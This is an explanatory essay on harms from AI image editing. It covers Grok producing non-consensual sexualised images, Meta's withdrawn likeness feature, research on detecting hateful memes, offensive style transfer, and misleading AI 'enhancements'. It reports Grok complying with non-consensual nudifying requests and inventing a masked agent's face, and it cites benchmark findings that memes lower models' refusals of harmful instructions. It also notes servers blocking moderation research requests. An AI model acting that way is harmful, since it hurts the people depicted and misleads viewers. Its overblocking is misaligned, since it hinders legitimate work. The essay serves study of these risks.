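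OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all of the same or nearly the same requests, so refusing them was feasible. The test doesn't show how often any of the four chatbots would have produced the images if the reporters had not mentioned consent, as most real users presumably don't. xAI sent Reuters an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". OpenAI said it had safeguards and monitored how its tools were used, and Meta said its tools would not comply with requests for non-consensual intimate images.

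X later added a setting that lets people block Grok from editing a picture when they upload it. According to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* (2026), the setting stops only edits that someone requests by tagging Grok in a reply. Only the uploader can turn it on, so a woman who appears in a friend's holiday picture has to rely on the friend to do it.

The problem continued after the January limits, both on Grok's website and on X. Social Media Today reported that, months after the limits, WIRED examined hundreds of public links to pictures and videos on the website and found that dozens led to sexualised material, some of it made without the subject's consent. On X, Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could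 analyse 50,041. They estimate that about 3 percent of these (some 1,500 conversations) resulted in non-consensual intimate imagery. Many of the requests were for step-by-step changes to outfit, pose or background. Fewer than half involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, while 54 percent involved a change into a sexualised outfit.

### What the counts measured

Four counts from the weeks of the surge became widely known, including one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

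| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, sorted by Google's Gemini model, with 100 checked by hand | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher (TechSpot) | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Images that Grok's account posted on X | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
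| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January, sorted by two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH (Engadget) | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000, sorted with an AI tool | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

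The New York Times and CCDH percentages are closer than they look, because the newspaper counted only women and aimed for a cautious estimate, while CCDH also counted men and children and treated swimwear as enough for an image to count. AI Forensics found that 81 percent of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, so roughly 43 percent of all the images in its sample showed women dressed that way. That is close to the newspaper's 41 percent, although AI Forensics sampled an earlier week and counted clothing rather than sexual content.

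Oh's rate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Averaged over the periods they cover, the New York Times figure comes to about 8,300 sexualised images of women an hour and the CCDH figure to about 11,400 sexualised images of anyone. Oh also estimated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualised, which would put its total output at about 7,900 an hour, whereas the New York Times total works out at more than 20,000. Unless Grok posted unusually few images during the 24 hours she studied, she probably captured only part of its output, which would make 6,700 too low.

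The estimate for children is based on far fewer images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children in its sample of 20,000, and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which does not account for mistakes about age. Bouchaud manually reviewed the images of people who looked 18 or younger in a sample of the same size, and found 30 of girls and young women in minimal attire. The two counts cover different weeks and use different definitions, so they can both be right, but the gap is a reason to treat 23,000 as a rough figure. Even the lower rate means many images at the volume Grok reached in January. According to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*, 29 of CCDH's 101 images were still publicly accessible on 15 January.

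All four counts cover only sexual content or scant clothing, so they leave out other forms of humiliation. CIR collected requests for an hour on 7 January and found 1,168 about pictures of women and 457 about pictures of men. Nearly all the requests about women were sexual. Requests about men were often meant to ridicule, for example by dressing a man as a terrorist, and about a third were not explicitly sexual. CIR searched by keyword, so its figures cover only the kinds of abuse it searched for and can't be used to estimate what share of all requests were abusive.

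AI Forensics repeated its measurement and found that the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. X did not announce its ban on revealing edits until the 14th, so most of the drop probably came from the restriction to subscribers or from unannounced changes by X. The measurement covers only X, and some users may have moved to the app.

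The later 3 percent from Fontana and colleagues does not show a further fall from 10 percent, because they counted only conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok supplied it. That is much narrower than counting everyone in a bikini. Their method also gives a reason for caution about software that sorts images. The AI model they used flagged 2,643 conversations, but combining its classifications with human annotation reduced the number to about 1,500. The earlier counts may not be as far off, since recognising swimwear is easier than judging a whole exchange, but they too relied heavily on AI classification.

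No count shows how many of the people depicted had agreed. CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its three million include pictures users made from text alone, with no photographed person to ask. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that the CCDH report gave no number for images made without consent. Musk's bikini picture and the picture the woman wanted deleted would count the same in CCDH's total. Fontana and colleagues come closer to measuring consent because they examined the request and compared the pictures before and after editing, but they too worked from public conversations and did not ask the people depicted.

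The number of victims is unknown as well. Bouchaud found that about 8,500 users had requested the 20,000 images in the AI Forensics sample, but could not tell how many different people the images showed, and one woman may appear in fifty of them. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6 percent of the images and concluded that most of the rest probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers. Fontana and colleagues, who looked only at the targets of intimate imagery, put private individuals at 22.7 percent, celebrities at 23.9 percent and content creators at 25.1 percent. A model that recognises only famous faces will misclassify many content creators as ordinary users, which may explain much of the difference.

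### Meta's withdrawn Instagram feature

Meta faced the same question six months later over a feature intended for much milder pictures. On 7 July 2026 it launched a new image generator, Muse Image. Users could type an @ sign and the name of a public Instagram account, and the tool would make new pictures featuring that person. Users didn't need a photo of the person, because Meta supplied it. Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts* reports that Meta's suggestions included birthday cards and memes of group trips.

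The feature covered all adults' public accounts by default. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that Meta did not notify people when someone used their likeness, and that those who objected had to find a setting and switch it off. Instagram said the setting gave people "control over how their content is used for creation". Meta also said the feature had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people.

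Those protections, if they worked, would have prevented much of what happened on X. They would not have satisfied the critics, who objected to using people's faces without permission even in harmless pictures. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted clear, documented consent before anyone used a person's likeness, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out.

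Meta's opt-out default has some merit, since a birthday card for a friend is usually welcome and a feature that works only for people who have signed up in advance would fail most of the time. But the default treats people who have never heard of the feature as having consented. It also covers every edit that the filter lets through, and someone who is happy to appear on a birthday card may not want to appear in a stranger's joke. Opting out may also come too late, as the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) states that withdrawing consent did not remove images that people had already made.

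An account holder cannot consent for everyone in the account's pictures. SAN's *Meta suddenly retracts new 'gross' AI feature* quotes a critic who asked about children's faces and about people whom creators film in public. Meta limited the feature to adults' accounts, but adults post pictures of their children. A parent who left the setting on might not have known about it, or might have been thinking only of her own face.

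Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after launch. It said that it had wanted to provide a useful creative tool and give people control, and that the feature had "missed the mark". SAG-AFTRA welcomed the decision, and Veiga (2026), in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, quotes the union as calling a feature that encouraged digital replicas without consent "unwise". There is no public count of the pictures people made in those three days, or of how many were offensive, so it is impossible to tell from this episode whether the filters would have worked under the kind of demand that Grok faced.

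The rest of Muse Image remained available. Users can still upload existing photos, including photos of other people, and have the tool change or combine them. Someone who wants to put an acquaintance on a birthday card now has to save the picture first, which takes a little longer but requires no more permission from the acquaintance than before.

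## Memes and style transfer that cause offence

A birthday card made from an acquaintance's photo usually includes a joke. The joke may hurt her even if she is happy to appear on the card, and sometimes the photo and the words are offensive only in combination.

### How harmless parts make an insult

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two memes that are mean rather than hateful. The first puts the words "love the way you smell today" on a photo of a skunk. On their own, the words are a compliment and the photo is an animal portrait. A viewer who sees them together looks for a connection, finds it in the smell of skunks, and reads the compliment as sarcasm. The second puts the words "look how many people love you" on a picture of a tumbleweed, which suggests a deserted place.

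Changing either the photo or the caption removes the insult. The compliment is sincere if the photo shows roses instead of a skunk, and the skunk photo merely illustrates a fact if the caption is "skunks have a very particular smell". An image editor can therefore produce an insult just by placing a user's sentence on a user's photo. This is requested harm, unlike when a model makes a caption insulting unprompted, and it can be hard to detect because the instruction, the sentence and the photo may all look innocent.

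A filter that checks pictures and words separately will miss such memes, and combining its two results doesn't solve the problem. The tumbleweed example shows why:

| | "Look how many people love you" | "Look how many people hate you" |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbleweed | Mean | Harmless |
| Crowd of people | Harmless | Mean |

Kiela and colleagues describe three of these combinations, and the fourth follows from reading the words and picture in the same way. Suppose a filter gives each picture and each sentence a score, and blocks a meme if its two scores add up to more than some limit. If it blocks both mean memes, their four scores must add up to more than twice the limit. The two harmless memes contain the same pictures and sentences, so their scores have the same total, and at least one of these memes must also exceed the limit. The filter will therefore either miss an insult or block a harmless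 meme, whatever the scores.

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a large test around this problem. They narrowed more than a million images from public groups in the United States down to about 46,000 candidate memes in English, without slurs. Trained annotators rebuilt memes from this pool using licensed stock photos, then rated them. A meme counted as hateful if it attacked people, directly or indirectly, over a characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Mocking a famous person for some other reason didn't count. For each hateful meme, the annotators tried to find a new picture and a new text that would each make the meme no longer hateful.

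The final collection has exactly 10,000 memes. In the test set, 40 percent are hateful only when the picture and words are combined, and 10 percent are hateful in the picture or the words alone. Another 40 percent are harmless versions of hateful memes, with either the picture or the words changed. The remaining 10 percent are unrelated harmless memes.

People classified 84.7 percent of the test memes correctly. A model given only the pictures managed 52.7 percent, barely better than guessing, and one given only the words managed 62.8 percent. Averaging the scores of a picture model and a text model raised this only to 63.2 percent. The best model, which processed picture and words together, reached 69.5 percent, though later publications list it at 64.7 percent. Both figures are at least 15 points below human accuracy. People still disagreed with the official label on about one meme in seven,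 which suggests that some labels are debatable.

### Where detection stands

Facebook also ran a contest based on the collection. VentureBeat reported that the top three entries had accuracies between 83.4 and 85.8 percent on the public leaderboard, about the same as people. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (Van and Wu, 2025) collects figures showing that five of the winning systems were right only 69.5 to 76.5 percent of the time on 2,000 new memes. Kiela and colleagues recommended a score for how reliably a system ranks hateful memes above harmless ones, and on that score the same winners reached 79 to 85 percent on the new memes. The leaderboard figures may have been ranking scores rather than accuracies, which could explain some of the gap.

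General-purpose models have improved since then. In *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection*, Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) tested five open models without special training. The best result on the 2020 memes was about 61 percent, and many results were close to chance. Van and Wu reached 75.5 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o by giving it a definition of hate speech and telling it to consider the picture and words together. When they asked only whether a meme was hateful, GPT-4o described one hateful example as "lighthearted and silly".

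Special training helps further. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain a meme before judging it. The model scored 81.1 on the 2020 collection, using a measure that balances missed hatred against false alarms. They left OpenAI's reasoning models out of the comparison because OpenAI's servers blocked more than 30 percent of the requests. Such blocking would also hinder human moderators.

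High scores on the 2020 collection may not carry over to other memes. Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, created 500 memes and made ten versions of each, changing only the group it referred to. GPT-5-mini was right on 74 percent of the 2020 test memes but only 58 percent of the new ones. Two thirds of the new memes are hateful, so a program that called every meme hateful would have scored 67 percent. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that models rely on shortcuts that work only for familiar collections. The new memes may also be harder, because the researchers chose formats that current models often mishandle.

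The models in that study made two kinds of error that matter for people who make memes. They missed hatred expressed as compassion or praise, and they flagged counterspeech (memes that answer or condemn hatred) because it mentions the same groups and uses similar words. A filter with this second fault would block some people replying to abuse. But much of the weakness may be fixable. When the researchers adjusted Alibaba's Qwen3 using 500 of their memes, its accuracy on the rest rose from 55 to 76 percent.

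*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found similar problems in small models. One missed about 70 percent of hateful memes. Another, Qwen2-7B, accurately described a meme about a family trip but failed to identify its cruelty. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their results are better evidence of which errors occur than of how often the best current models make them.

### What models write when the source is a meme

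A meme can also affect how a model responds to an instruction. In *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) built MemeSafetyBench, which contains 50,430 pairs of a real meme and a written instruction. They tested 14 open models from the InternVL, Qwen-VL and LLaVA families. They gave each model the instruction alone, with the meme, and after a first message asking it to describe the meme. The table shows results for the 46,599 pairs with harmful instructions.

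| What the model received | Refusals, average of 14 models | Harmful answers, average of 14 models | Refusals, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 65% | 24% | 90% | 2% |
| Meme and instruction together | 40% | 46% | 79% | 9% |
| Meme to describe first, then instruction | 48% | 37% | 80% | 9% |

Adding the meme made all 14 models refuse less often and give more harmful answers. Larger models were generally safer, but even Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the safest of them, gave harmful answers more than four times as often with the meme as without it.

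Memes may not be uniquely dangerous, however. In a smaller comparison of five models, every type of picture reduced refusals. The average refusal rate was 55 percent without a picture, 31 to 40 percent with artificial images or pictures of text, and 26 percent with memes. But a language model had written each instruction to suit its meme, while the researchers chose the other pictures at random from a broadly matching category. Memes may have reduced refusals more only because they fitted the instructions better.

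The harmful instructions in MemeSafetyBench include requests for scam emails and fake news, which do not seem benign. The other 3,831 pairs have harmless instructions and are closer to ordinary use. When the meme was present, no model gave harmful answers to more than 0.9 percent of these pairs. This is reassuring about openly harmful text but less so about jokes, because the software that labelled the answers assesses text and could easily miss an insult that depends on the picture, like the one about the skunk.

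In *From Meme to Threat*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied requests that sound more ordinary, to write a joke or slogan based on a meme. They collected 39 hateful memes, most from well-known antisemitic or racist meme families, and first tested whether seven open models understood them. Three of the researchers rated the models' answers. For memes presented without their names, the best model's answers averaged 3.9 out of 5 for informativeness and 4.1 for accuracy.

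The models understood some memes much less well. One described a symbol associated with Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in 2015, as a shield with a white onion. It gave a better answer once the researchers told it the meme's name. Some models also mistook hateful content for humour, describing an antisemitic caricature as a playful comment on stereotypes.

Ma and colleagues then asked four of the models to write something based on the memes. The models refused 5 to 28 percent of open requests for hate speech, but never refused a request for a joke or slogan. A text filter flagged more than 10 percent of the jokes and slogans as hateful, compared with about 40 percent of the texts written as hate speech. The jokes and slogans were therefore milder on average, but the filter scored them without the memes, so it may have missed some insults. The models could often explain what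 was wrong with a meme, but they seem to have stopped treating it as a reason for caution when asked for a joke.

An AI system can edit the hatred out of a meme instead of refusing to work on it. Van and Wu's UnHateMeme uses GPT-4o to classify whether the hatred is in the picture, the words or only the combination, then replaces the part responsible. For memes classified as hateful only in combination, the researchers made one version with a new picture and one with new words, so 490 hateful memes became 631 edited ones. Human experts judged 88.4 percent of the edited memes non-hateful, compared with 60.2 percent for a simpler system that chose at random which half to replace. In 68.8 percent of UnHateMeme's results, the meme was non-hateful and its picture and words made sense together.

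GPT-4o classified only 141 of the 490 memes (29 percent) as hateful through the combination of image and text. The share should have been about 80 percent, based on the design of Kiela and colleagues' test set. This error matters little here, because replacing either the image or the text of such a meme removes the hateful combination.

Van and Wu had in mind people who make hateful memes unintentionally. UnHateMeme could help someone who repeated a joke without understanding it, but a person who meant the insult can ignore the new version. The edit would be a nuisance for a campaigner who wants to show a hateful meme to condemn it. In one example, the system replaced the text on a city view with a positive message about security in Paris. If a service made such a change without telling the user, it would attribute to them an opinion they had never expressed.

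### The weeping woman in the style of Studio Ghibli

Style transfer can keep the people and events in a photograph but make them look heroic, sweet or ridiculous, without adding any words. A cartoon version of an arrest photo may show the same events but make them look funny, so checking the picture for accuracy will not settle whether it is offensive.

In late March 2025, people began using ChatGPT to redraw photos in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio known for gentle films such as *My Neighbor Totoro*. NDTV reported that OpenAI encouraged the trend and its chief executive, Sam Altman, used a Ghibli-style portrait as his profile picture. A request for a family photo in this style is among the most harmless an image editor can receive.

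On 27 March, the White House posted a Ghibli-style cartoon on X of an immigration officer handcuffing a weeping Dominican woman. The post received more than 51 million views in a day, according to *Studio Ghibli AI Generator*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme.

The cartoon had no caption, but it was attached to an earlier White House post about the woman's arrest in Philadelphia. As the Latin Times shows, that post of 18 March named her and called her a convicted fentanyl trafficker who had illegally re-entered the country after deportation. It also included a photo with the words "She wept when taken into custody", so the White House had already described the crying that the cartoon depicts.

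The case against the cartoon is that it demeaned her. The public already knew about the arrest, so the new picture mainly offered her misery as entertainment. The style made this worse by giving a moment of real distress the charm of a children's film. She also couldn't easily answer a government that had just arrested her. Her conviction may justify the arrest and even the publicity, but it doesn't justify joking about her crying.

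The drawing alone doesn't prove that the joke was at her expense. An immigrants' rights group could have posted the same cartoon to arouse pity, and a gentle style would have suited that purpose. The account that posted it and the accompanying message affected its meaning, much as a caption would. Other posts support the hostile reading. Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025) describes the White House's memes as "reveling in the outrage" of opponents. Michigan Public's *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* (2025) treats the cartoon as part of a wider use of inflammatory posts. Common Dreams calls artificial pictures of sobbing targets a "house style", and its other examples include an altered photo of the congressman Jimmy Gomez.

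Defenders can reply that immigration enforcement is a political matter, and that governments may use humour to argue about it just as their critics do. Political cartoons have always exaggerated and mocked, and many good ones are unkind. The White House itself pointed to an official's post that ended "The memes will continue" when a reporter asked about a photograph of another arrest, which the Associated Press (2026) described as manipulated.

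Satire is a weak defence of this cartoon. It deserves special tolerance largely because it lets people mock those with power over them, and here the government was mocking someone in its custody. Political speech is a stronger defence, but it mainly supports a right to post the picture, which could still be cruel.

Both replies are more persuasive against a general ban on restyling such photos. A rule against cartoons of weeping prisoners would also stop an artist from drawing the same arrest in protest, or a newspaper from illustrating a trial where cameras are forbidden. The White House could hire an illustrator instead, but a small protest group might not be able to afford one.

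### Offence and harm

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg separated offence from harm in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, a four-volume work of the 1980s. In his account, harming someone means wrongfully setting back their interests, such as health, livelihood, reputation or privacy, while offending someone means wrongfully causing them an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, shame or annoyance. He thought the law could sometimes prohibit offensive conduct, but only after weighing how strong, lasting and avoidable the offence was against the conduct's value and the motives behind it.

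His sense of harm is narrower than the one used in terms such as "requested harm", which can include insults. He was also asking what the state may punish. A developer that declines to draw a cartoon imposes a much smaller burden than a criminal court does, so it may reasonably act on weaker grounds.

The White House cartoon offended many people, but on Feinberg's test that would be a poor reason to ban it by law, because they could scroll past it and political speech has considerable value. The cartoon could also harm the woman by making it harder for her to find work or live unrecognised. The earlier post had already published her name, photo and conviction, but the cartoon brought them to a vast new audience. How much harm this added is unknown. The complaint that the cartoon demeaned her doesn't depend on that harm or on anyone's offence, since it would still apply if she never saw the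 picture and every viewer enjoyed it.

A daughter photographs her father asleep on the sofa, has an image editor turn him into a cartoon, and adds the words "Head of Security". If she sends it only to the family, the worst likely result is that he feels briefly embarrassed. But if he works as a night guard and she posts it publicly, his employer might take it as an admission that he sleeps at work and fire him, even though she took the photo on his day off. A model that receives only the photo and the caption has no information about his job.

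**A caricature of a leader.** A cartoonist asks an AI to redraw a prime minister as a weathervane after a third change of policy. The picture may infuriate the prime minister and may even lose them votes, which a politician has an interest in keeping. It still isn't harm in Feinberg's sense, because politicians have no right to keep votes that fair criticism would lose them. The answer changes if the caricature attacks the prime minister's race or religion. Kiela and colleagues make the same distinction in their definition of hate speech. Such a caricature also insults everyone else who shares that characteristic, including people who never ran for office.

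**A cartoon of a real death.** A stranger finds a news photo of a cyclist who died at a road crossing, has it redrawn as a cheerful cartoon, and posts it as a joke. The cyclist's widow can't avoid the offence by looking away, because just knowing that the picture exists is painful. Feinberg called this profound offence, and one of his examples was the mistreatment of dead bodies. The joke has little value compared with her distress, so a developer would have good reason to refuse the request. If people keep sending her the picture until she can't sleep or work, they also harm her. Whether the joke harms the cyclist is more controversial. Feinberg believed that some interests survive a person's death, while critics object that there is no longer anyone to harm.

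A road-safety campaign might want a cartoon of the same crash for a school poster because the photograph would be too distressing for children. The widow herself might have asked for it.

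## Edits and enhancements that mislead viewers

A realistic edit can mislead viewers because it can pass for a photograph, which a cheerful cartoon of a road accident rarely would. This can happen even when the user asked only for a sharper picture.

### Deception and intent

Deceiving someone requires causing them to believe something false, and many philosophers add that the deceiver must intend this. Suppose a woman asks an image editor to sharpen a blurred photo of her great-grandmother, then puts the result on a family history website. The editor has given the great-grandmother a narrower nose and different eyes, so cousins who never met her now have a false belief about her face. But if deception requires intent, nobody deceived them, because the woman thought the picture was accurate and the software had no intent to deceive.

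In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms uses a looser definition, which counts misinformation as deception if it systematically benefits the sender and harms the receiver. He does so partly because biologists describe some animals as deceptive without attributing intentions to them. Some female fireflies, for example, imitate the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that respond. By this definition, a product that regularly won customers by inventing detail might be deceptive, but one botched family portrait wouldn't be.

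These definitions matter for blame, but they matter less to the cousins, who are wrong about the face either way. That is a reason to call a picture deceptive regardless of intent, but to accuse people of deceiving only if they meant to mislead or didn't care whether they did. The woman's mistake also stops being innocent if a cousin shows her a better photo and she leaves the sharpened one up without comment.

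A picture is false if it shows something that was not in front of the camera, but a real picture can also be used falsely, as evidence of something it doesn't show. Someone who posts an unedited photo of a 2019 flood as today's news does this. A false picture can also be used honestly, as when a museum displays a digitally restored portrait and marks the parts that a computer filled in.

### Why an editor cannot recover lost detail

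Ordinary sharpening raises the contrast along edges that are already in a photo. Some methods recover real detail by combining several frames of a video, because each frame holds slightly different information. A single small or badly blurred picture has no other frames to draw on, so any new detail in the sharpened version must come from outside the picture.

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) presented a program that can turn a blocky face of 16 by 16 pixels into a portrait of 1024 by 1024. The portrait has 4,096 pixels for each pixel in the original, which contains too little information to determine them all. Most of the detail therefore comes from what the program's face generator learned from its training pictures.

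PULSE doesn't start from the blurred photo and add detail. It searches for an invented face that would look like the photo if someone shrank it:

1. A generator called StyleGAN turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face.
2. The program shrinks this face to the size of the input.
3. It measures the difference between the shrunken face and the input, ‖DS(I_SR) − I_LR‖. Here I_SR is the sharp face, I_LR is the low-resolution input and DS is the shrinking operation.
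4. It adjusts the list of numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats the process until the difference is small enough.

The program also searches only lists of numbers from which StyleGAN tends to make realistic faces. A successful result therefore looks real and matches the input when shrunk, but many different faces can do both. Menon and colleagues show several visibly different faces that all shrink to the same blurry picture, and without the original, any of them could be the right one.

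Earlier programs tended to produce soft, smeared faces because, the paper explains, their developers trained them to minimise the average squared error. The best answer by that measure is a blend of all the faces that fit the input. If half the candidates have a mole and half don't, the blend has a faint smudge. PULSE instead chooses one candidate and draws it sharply. Its face looks better than the blend, but with the blend, viewers can see from the smudge that information is missing.

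In June 2020, people gave PULSE a pixelated photo of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. The most likely reason is that white faces were common in StyleGAN's training pictures, so PULSE's search often ended at one. The result could still have passed PULSE's own test, because that compares only the shrunken pictures.

General-purpose editors work differently. They redraw the source from noise, usually without checking that the new picture would shrink back to the old one. CamerAgX's *Your images, ChatGPT and the “highly plausible reconstruction”* (2026), a photography blog post, tests photo restoration and describes ChatGPT predicting the most likely details of familiar things such as leaves, tree bark, hair and clothing. Likely details are nearly as good as the true ones for a forest in the background of a holiday photo, but not for a face or anything else that viewers will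 use to identify someone or settle an argument.

### Readers of political news

On the night of the US midterm elections in November 2026, Olivia Reingold, a journalist at The Free Press, posted a photo of a woman's shoes and handbag at a party for Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race. Reingold wrote that she had spotted Valentino heels, a Chanel bag and other luxury goods there. Readers took this as a dig at the Democratic Party, which claims to represent workers.

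Viewers soon became suspicious of the picture's glossy look. According to Landymore (2026), in *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters*, some ran it through detection tools, which found an OpenAI watermark. Staff at Vanity Fair noticed that the bag did not match other Chanel designs and that the shoe straps had several holes that real Valentino straps lack.

Reingold replied that she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the photo, and that the woman was real and was wearing those items. The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* quotes her conclusion, "The observation holds", and objects that the processing added made-up details to the picture.

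Reingold was in the room and may well be right about the woman, and nothing shows that she meant to mislead anyone about the brands. But she posted the photo as evidence, and ChatGPT got wrong the details an expert would use to tell a designer bag from a copy. After the edit, readers had only her word for it. They could have judged for themselves if she had posted the dim original with the same sentence.

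News organisations can be misled too. In January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026) traces a picture of him that several outlets used to an official staff portrait, which was available only as a poor photo of a photo. An unknown person had put it through an AI model to make it clearer, and the garbled embroidery on his uniform revealed the edit. That person may simply have wanted a dignified picture of him. The outlets had less excuse, since checking where a picture comes from is part of their work.

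Another picture purported to show the shooting itself. The fact-checker PolitiFact found that it was AI-generated and suggested that it may have begun as a request to "enhance" a video frame. An invented detail could do much more damage here, because what Pretti had in his hand was central to whether the shooting was justified. The authentic videos show him holding a phone, not his handgun, before agents tackled him and took the weapon.

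In the same month, the White House altered a photo of another arrest. This was the image its official had defended with the words "The memes will continue". On 22 January, Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photo of the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong after her arrest over a protest at a Minnesota church. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* describes her expression as neutral. About half an hour later, the White House posted what seemed to be the same photo, but with her sobbing. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that her face also appeared darker. The White House's caption called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of orchestrating "church riots".

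The post did not disclose the change, the Daily Herald reported (*White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*). Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, told The Intercept (*White House Doctored Photo With AI*, 2026) that she had been "calm, rational, and dignified". Levy Armstrong then released her own video of the arrest, the Associated Press reported.

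Calling the picture a meme is a weak defence. A meme can exaggerate without deceiving because viewers recognise it as a joke, and the White House's cartoon of a weeping woman was obviously a drawing. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes this picture as "highly realistic", and it came from an official account announcing an arrest. Noem's post let viewers compare the two versions, but only if they knew there were two. The expression was the only important thing that changed, so it is hard to see the edit as an accident.

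Two defence lawyers disagreed about how much this could affect her case. Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that the picture made her look "weak and scared" and that some people might see this as a sign of guilt. Ron Kuby thought the prosecution itself was the real outrage and that the picture would not lead a judge to dismiss the charges.

### People looking for a suspect

Users who wanted to identify a masked immigration agent misled themselves as well as others. On 7 January 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in Minneapolis. Within hours, people on X were uploading screenshots from eyewitness videos, in which the agent wore a mask, and asking Grok to remove it. Grok generated an image of an unmasked face.

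Duke (2026), in *Fact Check*, reports that no one had recorded the agent without his mask before or after the shooting, so the pictures could not be clearer versions of a real image of his uncovered face. A blurred image limits what the sharp face could look like, but a mask hides the nose, mouth and jaw completely, so the model can base them only on the visible part of the face and on what faces usually look like. Gizmodo called the result about as useful as a random photo from the internet. An expert quoted in NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) warned that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details" even when the result looks clear.

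The users understandably wanted to identify a government agent who had killed someone. But an invented face can resemble a real person who was nowhere near Minneapolis, and strangers may then accuse him of the killing, especially if they urgently want an answer and the image is convincing.

The image became more misleading when it was copied to other sites. In the original thread, anyone could see that a user had asked a chatbot to remove the agent's mask. Elsewhere, the generated face could circulate without that request and be presented as real. PolitiFact gave its lowest rating, "Pants on Fire", to claims that the images showed the real agent.

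### Students, pharmacists and parents

In September 2026, Stanford students discovered that a photo on a banner in a student housing centre had been altered. The original, taken at a Lunar New Year dinner in 2024, included a Hispanic student named Billy Ramirez. The university's housing and dining department had used AI to replace him with a Black woman who doesn't exist. Xu (2026) reports in *University confirms use of AI-edited photo amid controversy* that the department also slimmed two other students' faces and put the students in Stanford merchandise.

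Stanford said that both the edit and the failure to disclose it broke its rules, which strictly prohibit using AI to alter images of Stanford people. It removed the banners and promised more staff training. Its statement to ABC News (*Students outraged after Stanford University uses AI to alter race, appearances*, 2026) gave no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether someone asked for a different student or only for different clothes. If the request was only about clothes, nobody asked for a different woman, and the staff's mistake was hanging the banner without comparing it with the photo.

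Molloy (2026), in *Stanford R&DE Uses AI to Race Swap Students for Advertising*, attributed the edit to the university's "ideological and racial preferences". Ramirez told the same student newspaper that he found the edit hilarious at first, but that being left out made him feel "silenced and erased". He later said that Stanford wanted to look diverse without doing enough to become so. Xu reports that Black students made up 5.8 percent of the undergraduate class of 2029, down from 7 percent the year before, and Hispanic students 12.4 percent, down from 15 percent.

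Viewers could wrongly believe that the woman in the banner attends Stanford, which hardly matters to most of them. They could also wrongly believe that the picture records an actual moment of student life, and prospective students might rely on that when deciding whether they would fit in. Advertisers often stage such scenes with models, which can mislead in the same way, but here the department already had a real photo and had used it unaltered before.

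People also alter photos of themselves to get weight-loss drugs. PetaPixel's *British People Fatten Themselves With AI to Get Weight Loss Drugs* (2026) describes how ITV News reporter Cree Summer Houghton edited pictures of herself to look heavier, sent them to online pharmacies, and obtained Mounjaro from three. Houghton also spoke to a woman identified only as Sophie, who had struggled with her body image and said that such an edit took five minutes.

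Houghton consented to the edit, and her purpose was to expose the weakness. The same pictures would have deceived nobody for long if she had sent them to a friend as a joke. They were dangerous because a pharmacist was relying on them to decide whether a drug was suitable. UK rules call for either a two-way consultation or independent verification of what the patient says. Roz Gittins of the pharmacy regulator told ITV that one photo was not enough, and that the regulator had taken action against about 18 pharmacies whose online services fell short of its standards. A second photo wouldn't help much if the patient can edit that one too, but a video call would be harder to fake.

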